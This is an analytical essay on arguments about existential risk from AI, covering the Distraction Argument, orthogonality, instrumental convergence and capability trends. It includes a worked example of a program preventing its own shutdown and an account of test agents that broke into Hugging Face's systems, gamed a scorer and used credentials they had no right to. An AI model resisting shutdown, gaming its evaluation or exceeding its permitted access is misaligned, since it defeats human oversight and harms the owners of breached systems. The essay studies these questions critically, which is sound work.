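People often combine an objection that challenges a link in the argument with one that doesn't. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 newspaper interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and added that talk of existential threats takes the focus away from more important things. Her doubt about values challenges the goals link, so supporters need to answer it. Her point about focus could be right or wrong regardless of whether she is right about values. A supporter who answers only the point about focus leaves the more serious objection unanswered.

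### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics mostly make their case in newspapers, interviews and blog posts, where they rarely set it out step by step. They therefore reconstructed three popular arguments, one of which holds that people will have several checkpoints at which to stop a dangerous AI and so concerns the control link. The other two are about priorities. The most familiar is the Distraction Argument:

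1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - more hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders aim their proposals at future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

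The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the warnings followed. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but executives are prominent in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy played risks down. They find little evidence that AI companies focus consistently on the future, and they cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks.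 Their example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also doubt the second premise, since attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to another. A government worried about distant risks may also regulate today's systems more strictly. They concede that there could be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the claims in the Distraction Argument are "largely unsupported".

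That verdict is fair to the argument as the paper states it, but parts of the paper's case are thin. Having no evidence that warnings attract investment is different from having evidence that they don't, and Newsom is only one politician. The whistleblowers' complaint is weak evidence because a company could silence its own staff about safety and still talk in public about distant dangers. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the evidence the paper cites, but it doesn't make either premise of the Distraction Argument true.

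Even if both of its premises are true, the Distraction Argument does not show that extinction is less likely, because its conclusion is about where attention goes, not about any of the four links. Similarly, a city on a geological fault may also have a contaminated water supply. Its mayor may be right to repair the pipes before strengthening the bridges, and an engineer could even show that talk of earthquakes has delayed the repairs, but none of this would make an earthquake less likely.

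How much public attention the risk of extinction deserves depends on how likely extinction is. Almost any attention would be excessive if the chance were one in a billion, but it would be hard to call the subject a distraction if the chance were one in ten. People who call it a distraction often seem to assume that the risk is tiny. They may be right, but the Distraction Argument doesn't show that the risk is tiny, so they need to defend that assumption separately.

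### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to groups. One group saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

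Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The February experiment asked only about capability, and the May one only about likelihood and impact. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. Instead, the capability rating for immediate harms rose by 0.18 of a point in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could be chance after accounting for the number of hypotheses tested.

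One result suggested that headlines about catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In June the same rating was 0.11 higher, a difference well within the range of chance. Based on the p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report, the June result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 of a point. The June experiment was also the larger one, although it included no Britons.

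The phrase "do not distract" in the paper's title is therefore a little stronger than the results support. Two other wordings fit the data better. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, and Hoes says in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

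The experiments also test only part of the Distraction Argument. The four effects in its first premise concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, not how worried ordinary people are, and a short survey of the public can't show what those groups do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly argues that the result weighs against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Separate ratings can also miss a trade-off, since someone may give both dangers eight out of ten and still write to their representative about only one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

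Participants also rated the potential impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones. This is hard to explain if they were all picturing the death of every human being, since the immediate risks included biased software and lost jobs. Some may have pictured a lesser disaster, or scored every serious harm so high that they could not rate extinction much higher. Either way, a person can express concern about "existential risk" in a survey without having considered extinction.

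### The Argument from Human Frailty

The other argument about priorities starts from the idea that present and near-future AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, gullible or malicious. Swoboda and colleagues call these limitations human frailty, and include those of organisations. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
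2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever the risk of extinction.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

Therefore, there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

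Swoboda and colleagues object most strongly to the last premise. Good reasons to reduce carelessness don't show that nobody should also study AI takeover, and studying it may be the only way to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most. A laboratory can't train its staff to avoid a fatal mistake if nobody has worked out what the mistake would be.

Swoboda and colleagues also question the claim that human frailty always plays a part. Researchers in different countries might each publish a sensible result, and the results might prove dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can reply that combining them without due care was itself a human failing. But answering every example this way makes the claim true of any technology, and so uninformative about AI in particular. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their frailties well enough, and that with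 a superintelligent AI they would probably get only one chance. They accept the argument's point that ordinary precautions could reduce many serious risks, but conclude that it doesn't establish that there is little need to study the extreme ones.

This argument comes closer to the four links than the Distraction Argument does, because human failings would help to explain how people lost control of an AI. Even so, it leaves the probability alone. If catastrophe requires human frailty, then:

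P(catastrophe) ≤ P(human frailty)

The chance that somebody involved in AI will be careless or greedy is close to 100%, so this upper limit rules out almost nothing. To justify a lower probability, a defender of the argument would have to forecast that people will reduce the relevant failings in time, which the argument does not do. Someone who accepts the first premise and has a low opinion of human nature could reasonably become more worried.

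The argument could still be right about how to spend money. Even if the chance of an AI takeover were high, research on it might achieve nothing, so inspecting laboratories and training engineers might prevent more harm per dollar.

### Why people object this way

Psychologists have studied how people handle arguments for decades. None of the work described here was about AI, so it can only suggest explanations.

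People tend to judge whether a conclusion follows by whether it is believable, a well-established finding called *belief bias*. For example, someone might argue that everything that learns can make mistakes, AI systems can make mistakes, and therefore AI systems learn. The conclusion sounds right, so it is easy to miss that it doesn't follow, since things that can't learn might make mistakes too. In experiments in 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted roughly 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only about 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Believability also affected how people judged valid arguments, though less strongly.

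If belief bias operates here, people who find extinction absurd will tend to say the conclusion doesn't follow even when it does, and people who already expect extinction will tend to overlook a missing step. It can still be reasonable to doubt the premises because the conclusion seems very improbable.

In a study published in 1991, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people of various ages and levels of education about social problems such as crime and unemployment. She asked what caused the problem, how they knew, and what someone who disagreed might say to show that they were wrong. Nearly everyone had a theory, but only 16% consistently gave genuine evidence for theirs. About 30% offered what Kuhn called pseudoevidence, an example or story that merely illustrates the theory. People with more education did better.

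When Kuhn asked for a counterargument, some people named a different cause without giving any reason to doubt the one they had proposed. Replying to the four-link argument with "The real danger is corporations" has the same form. It names another danger without saying what is wrong with the original one, and both can be real. But the resemblance is only in form. Someone who gives this reply may understand the difference between naming another danger and rebutting the argument, and simply want to change the subject.

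Guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, most of them experts or close to the field, mostly disagree in ways that do engage the argument. Koçak and colleagues compared the reasoning behind 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and used language models to find the claims on which opposing speakers contradicted each other. They then picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If every type of premise were equally disputed, each type would make up the same share of the disagreements as it does of the premises.

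| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

(Definitions make up the small remainder.)

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the dangers are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and says that past breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy says that an existential mistake allows no second attempt. They therefore disagree largely about the step in the argument that concerns control, and either could change his mind depending on what happens as AI systems improve.

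This doesn't show that experts object better than everybody else. The guests had two or three hours to explain themselves to a knowledgeable interviewer, whereas most people's views on AI are recorded in a survey answer or an online comment. Koçak and colleagues didn't study non-specialists, so their results don't show how well non-specialists would do in the same kind of interview.

### The same test for supporters

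Supporters also claim more than their evidence shows, most simply when they replace "could" with "will". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, accuses two well-known 2025 works of excessive certainty: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads both as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade.

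Anyone who holds that view has a lot to prove, because for the four links to have a combined probability of 95%, each would need a probability of nearly 99% on average, given the ones before it. A list of eminent people who think the risk deserves attention is far from enough to support such high probabilities. But critics can misstate a supporter's claim too. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "if", and someone can believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone while hoping that nobody will build one.

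Supporters may also shift the burden of proof by demanding that critics show AI to be safe. Price gives the best defence of an unequal burden. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a comparison, with about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year. He treats that rate, roughly one accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He concludes that the case for setting the concern aside must meet an exceedingly high standard.

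This is a sensible rule about what to investigate, but it does not make any of the four links more probable. If a critic can't prove that an AI would be controllable, that doesn't show that it would escape. People can use Price's rule to decide how to act on a probability, but they have to get the probability from somewhere else, so a supporter who relies on the rule still has to argue for the links.

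Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". If so, the objection fails, but his argument then depends mostly on how good those estimates are.

A more serious fault is to hold a belief that no observation could count against. Suppose a supporter says that an AI that misbehaves in a test has revealed dangerous goals, and that one that behaves well is hiding them. A deceptive system really might behave well in tests, so good behaviour may be weak evidence of safety. But it can't be no evidence at all if bad behaviour is evidence of danger. With H for "this system has dangerous goals" and E for "it misbehaves in the test", probability theory requires that:

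P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability a reader gives to a system being dangerous before a test is an average of the two possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. Suppose she starts at 20%, and thinks that a dangerous system would misbehave in 30% of such tests and a safe one in 10%. Her estimate should rise to about 43% if the system misbehaves and fall to about 16% if it behaves well. The fall is small because most dangerous systems would also pass, but a supporter of the argument who wouldn't lower her estimate at all after good behavior can't consistently raise it after misbehavior.

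The same rule applies to a critic who treats every chatbot mistake as proof that AI is weak and dismisses every success as a trick. If the mistakes are evidence against the argument's claim about AI capability, some of the successes must be evidence for it.

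## Whether an AI would have goals that threaten people

The first link in the argument is that some advanced AI systems will have goals that conflict with human survival. A goal here is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards even when circumstances change. A chess program has a goal in this sense, whether or not it wants to win, because it looks for moves that lead to checkmate whatever its opponent does. For the first link to be true, some AI would have to steer towards an outcome that people could not survive. The outcome could sound harmless, such as a very large number of finished calculations, if reaching it would use up things that people need.

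The argument that an AI could have goals that threaten people doesn't require it to have hatred, consciousness or human-like desire. Films about dangerous machines usually include all three, with a computer that resents its makers or wants to rule. Someone with such films in mind will naturally reply that a computer can't hate anybody. They may be right, but that doesn't count against the argument.

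Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, traces human-like images of AI to a habit of attributing human motives to things, as when a driver says that the car didn't want to start. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Filmmakers who give a computer a lust for power make the same mistake, as does anyone who expects a computer to feel grateful to its makers or tire of a pointless task. Imagining AI as human-like can therefore make people too relaxed as well as too frightened.

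### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal (one pursued for its own sake) could be. In his example, a superintelligence wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

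The thesis is about whether an AI could have dangerous goals, not whether it is likely to. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Accepting the thesis removes one reason for confidence, the idea that an AI would become good simply by becoming intelligent, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to expect a disaster.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell seems to have had something like that idea in mind when she said of a superintelligent system, in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from being moved by it. A con artist, for example, has to understand well what his victims care about to exploit them. Bostrom appeals to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief, even about what is good, can't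 make anyone act without a desire.

Some philosophers disagree with Hume and think nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. Bostrom answers that his orthogonality thesis would hold even then, because an AI might have other desires strong enough to override that motive, or might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. But these answers only show that an intelligent AI *could* be indifferent to us. If Mitchell meant that the systems people actually build will care about human values, the thesis can't refute her, because that depends on how people train them.

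The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, one premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say the first is about *general* intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, and the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed goal. A brilliant planner could plausibly count sand forever, but this is harder to believe of something that can think about any subject, including whether to keep counting. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

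*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies directly that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A system that could out-plan people in science, business and war would be dangerous whether or not it ever examined its goals. This reply makes the argument consistent, since both premises now concern the same ability. It leaves open whether anyone could build a system with such wide-ranging skill that never reflected on its goals. Even if nobody could, reflection might not help, because the system would need some standard for judging its goals, and that standard might be the goals it already had. But people sometimes give up an ambition after thinking about it, and it isn't obvious that an AI never would.

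### Useful steps towards almost any goal

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, says that some of an AI's behavior can be predicted even if its final goal could be nearly anything, because certain intermediate goals help with almost any final one. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) warns that AI systems with harmless goals won't necessarily be harmless. His standard example is a chess-playing robot, which has a reason to avoid being turned off because it couldn't play chess while off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, while members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it.

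A simple example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a program is scored by the number of chess games it wins. It is due to play 100 games and wins 60% of those it plays. After the twentieth game, there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off permanently. It could prevent this, but that would take the time of five games.

Expected wins if it allows the shutdown = 0.6 × (20 + 0.5 × 80) = 36

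Expected wins if it prevents the shutdown = 0.6 × 95 = 57

The program scores 21 more by staying in operation, although survival itself adds nothing to its score. The difference would be the same if it were translating documents or counting sand, which is why Bostrom calls staying in operation a convergent intermediate goal.

They wouldn't come out the same with every set of numbers:

| Games due | Chance of shutdown after game 20 | Expected wins if it allows this | Expected wins if it prevents this |
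|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 36 | 57 |
| 100 | 5% | 57.6 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 3,006 | 5,997 |

When shutdown is unlikely, preventing it isn't worth five games. If the score counted only the game in progress, a shutdown afterwards wouldn't affect it. Bostrom limits his claim to goals that extend some way into the future, and says that an agent would care about its survival only "to some degree".

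Besides staying in operation, another such intermediate goal is protecting one's present goals. A program that values winning at chess will win less if someone changes it to value draughts, so it has a reason to prevent the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the chess robot would benefit from more computing power, money for chess books and tutors, and copies of itself in different places in case one is destroyed. Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word for these goals because it suggests an urge. He points out that most adults file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

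People who regard AI systems as mere tools may think it is confused to talk about an AI's goals, since in their view a chatbot no more has goals than a hammer does. Researchers are themselves divided over whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or an agent. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that anything with a definite objective will act *as if* it also had instrumental goals. The words "as if" limit the claim to behaviour, so a critic can accept it without granting that the machine has an inner life.

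A better version of the objection is that many AI systems have no definite objective of this kind. A program that translates one page and stops has no goal that continuing to run would serve. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many arguments for instrumental convergence assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which may not be obvious. The assumption looks weakest for systems that answer one question at a time. It is more plausible for agents, which companies build to work through long tasks on their own, because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be of little use.

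### From a useful step to a deadly one

David Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that power would help with many goals. His complaint is that supporters move from this to a much stronger claim without arguing for it. He separates three claims:

- Power would make it easier to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

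Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he likes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, very few people pursue power to the point of wanting to rule the world.

Suppose the chess program also loses 100 points if it harms anybody, and that it can prevent the shutdown only by harming someone. With 100 games to play, preventing the shutdown would gain it only 21 points, so it would allow the shutdown. With 10,000 games to play, it would gain 2,991 points, so it would harm someone to prevent the shutdown. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment *rapid swamping*, in which the agent places some value on not disempowering people, but feasible progress towards another goal can outweigh it. He also describes *catastrophic underweighting*, in which the agent gives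 human disempowerment far too little weight from the start. The first link requires one of these, or something about as bad, because an AI with a milder misalignment, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, would pose little threat.

A system can end up with the wrong goal in two familiar ways. In *reward mis-specification*, the developers reward something that only resembles what they want. Developers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that served it well in training and then pursues it where it no longer fits. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys in a place full of them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that many involve very simple systems, and that none shows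 misalignment close to the scale the argument requires.

Some supporters have tried to show mathematically that an AI would have goals that threaten people. The best-known result comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. In a much simplified version, an agent can end up in any of six states and stay there, and one of the six is being switched off. Six different values are assigned to the states in every possible way. Being switched off gets the highest value in only one in six of these assignments, so in the other five in six the agent does best by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that options which keep more possibilities open tend to be optimal under most ways of rearranging the values. They also conjecture that such agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

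One of Thorstad's three replies is that the theorem concerns only avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal was to save the whales would seek that too.

Another reply replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, and does things like counting sheep there. If Dreamland has 995 states and there are five others, the best state lies in Dreamland in 99.5% of deals. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If a supporter accepts that, there is an easy way to make these agents harmless. The supporter could instead say that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states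 is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Thorstad's last reply is that an AI with good values wouldn't have them by luck. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make him a criminal. But he didn't narrowly escape becoming one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

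These replies seem to me*—*

though supporters may disagree*—*strong against the theorem but weaker against the first link. The link says only that *some* advanced systems will have dangerous goals, whereas Thorstad attacks the claim that a wide range of agents would. One system in a thousand might be enough, provided the other three links held for that system. But a supporter who retreats to "some" loses the general reason for expecting trouble, and has to explain how ordinary training would produce the exception.

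### Values learned from people

Critics' best reason to expect training to go well is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. It immediately refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. People who worried earlier about literal-minded machines assumed that programmers would have to write human values down as a formula, but a model doesn't need one if it can already infer the unstated limits on a request like "cure cancer".

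The answer shows that the model can say what a decent person would say. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had a task, the means to carry it out and a reason to cut corners, since a dishonest person would also have said no. Human writing also records much greed and cruelty, and developers go on to train their models by rewarding success at tasks, which may teach them something else. Bostrom makes a related point about copying a human brain into a computer, which would reproduce a human mind much more closely than a language model does. The copy might inherit the person's motives, but the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

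### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

An incident in July 2026 bears on the difference between knowing a rule and following it. Agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' written reasoning with help from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

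Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which nobody had intended. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR had AI systems sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
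| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks by the permitted method, but they pursued an unintended goal, a passing score. Their interest in infrastructure and credentials looks like instrumental convergence, since both are useful for many purposes. Nothing in the table resembles a wish to harm people. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put great effort into deceiving the scorer.

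The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the chess example better than the films. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their attempts, so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". A chess program with no chance of winning another game would similarly gain nothing by staying in operation. But some agents helped others at no benefit to themselves, which a simple score-maximiser wouldn't do. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they helped.

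The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, from an account the agents had no right to use, with a polite request for access. That agent thought the email was probably unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

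 Of all the agents in about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did.

This counts against the hope that a model that understands a rule will follow it. It also complicates Thorstad's bank example, because these agents had scruples as well as a goal, and they usually pursued the goal anyway. However, the act they had scruples about was a break-in at a company, which is far less serious than accepting someone's death.

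Even the smaller conclusion calls for caution. METR did not have time to check in detail how the reasons were sorted, and it relied heavily on a model that itself accounted for about 5% of the agents. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Products on sale may therefore behave better, and future systems may behave better or worse.

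The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades such incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to conceal this. An agent could score high on both without being willing to hurt anybody.

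A reader can separate the two questions by splitting the first link into two parts. Suppose that before the incidents of 2026 she thought it 60% likely that some advanced systems would knowingly pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and 30% likely that, if so, some would pursue them at the cost of human survival. Her probability for the link was then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The incidents might reasonably raise the 60% to nearly 100%, but that alone can't raise her probability for the link above 30%. To justify a higher figure, she would need to know how much harm such systems would accept in pursuit of a goal, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse.

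## Whether an AI could become capable enough

The second link is the claim that some AI systems with dangerous goals will be more capable than people at things that bring power, such as strategy, science, hacking and persuasion. If people could outdo such a system at all of these, it would do little harm. The people resisting it would usually be a group, so a program that plans better than any single general might still lose to a defence ministry. However, a developer can run thousands of copies of a program. The third link covers whether the system could reach a laboratory or a weapon.

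None of this depends on whether the system is "really" intelligent. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by a system's outputs. Other philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, have argued that even a computer that simulated a human brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't require them to be wrong, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Similarly, a program that took someone's savings would cause the same financial loss whether or not it understood what money is.

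Another objection is that intelligence isn't one quantity, so it makes no sense to call a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define his terms. In the written version, Chalmers defines them by comparison with human intelligence. He also gives a form of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. This form requires one ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability, and a second ability that people care about and that increases when the first does.

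That answers the complaint about definitions, but it raises the factual question of how far improvement in one ability brings improvement in others. An AI that gets better at programming may also get better at science but improve much less at diplomacy. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations "a substantive open question". The objection that intelligence isn't one thing is therefore a good reply to talk of godlike machines, but a weaker reply to the claim that an AI could surpass people at a particular list of tasks.

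### Where capability stands

METR, the organisation that studied the attack on Hugging Face, tracks a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The time horizon doubled about eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview.

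The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

One form of the objection that AI "only predicts words" is that systems built this way can't carry out long tasks or cope with unfamiliar problems. These results have badly weakened that claim, but they don't settle whether the same methods can produce superhuman planning or science.

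The scores support only limited conclusions. A 16-hour horizon means that the model fails about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that failure rate would be high for an attempt at a secret takeover. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 37 points higher, at 99.9%, on the same day when it ran in different software, with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. The software accounted for the whole difference. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

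Performance also varies with the kind of work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the developers' own tests of their models on AI research tasks. The models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but did badly at complex debugging. Cunningham and his colleagues, most of them economists, expect the fastest progress in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics.

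Strategy in the world is a very different task from tests such as ARC-AGI-3. A government decides whether to trust an AI only once, over months, and may hide what it thinks. The AI would have few chances to practise and no automatic score to learn from. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that some hacking skill carries over from tests to real companies, so it would be wrong to dismiss the tests. But nobody has shown that an AI can out-plan a determined state, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that.

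### Growth that doubles

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it increases by a constant proportion. People tend to picture a straight line, so they are surprised by how fast a debt grows at compound interest. The bias may also affect how people judge AI.

If an AI can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and this length doubles every four months, it will reach 128 hours after a year. Someone who has watched that year and assumes the growth is linear will expect the length to increase by another 112 hours in each year that follows.

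| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Adding 112 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 128 hours (about three working weeks) | 128 hours |
| 2 years | 1,024 hours (about half a working year) | 240 hours |
| 3 years | 8,192 hours (about four working years) | 352 hours |

After three years the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of 23, even though the two forecasters agreed on all the evidence at the end of the first year.

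Correcting for the bias doesn't show that the doubling will continue. If each doubling took two months longer than the one before, the first ten would take almost eleven years instead of three years and four months. The slowdown would be hard to notice early on, because the second doubling would come only two months late.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses world population as an example of a trend that didn't last. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

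AI's recent progress has depended on rapid growth in its inputs. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at leading companies have recently doubled or tripled each year. Companies can't keep that up indefinitely, because they would run out of electricity, money or people. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But almost any trend levels off eventually, so this objection counts against the second link only if there is a reason to think AI will level off *before* it surpasses people at the relevant tasks. Recent results have made some of the lower proposed limits hard to defend.

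### The argument for an intelligence explosion

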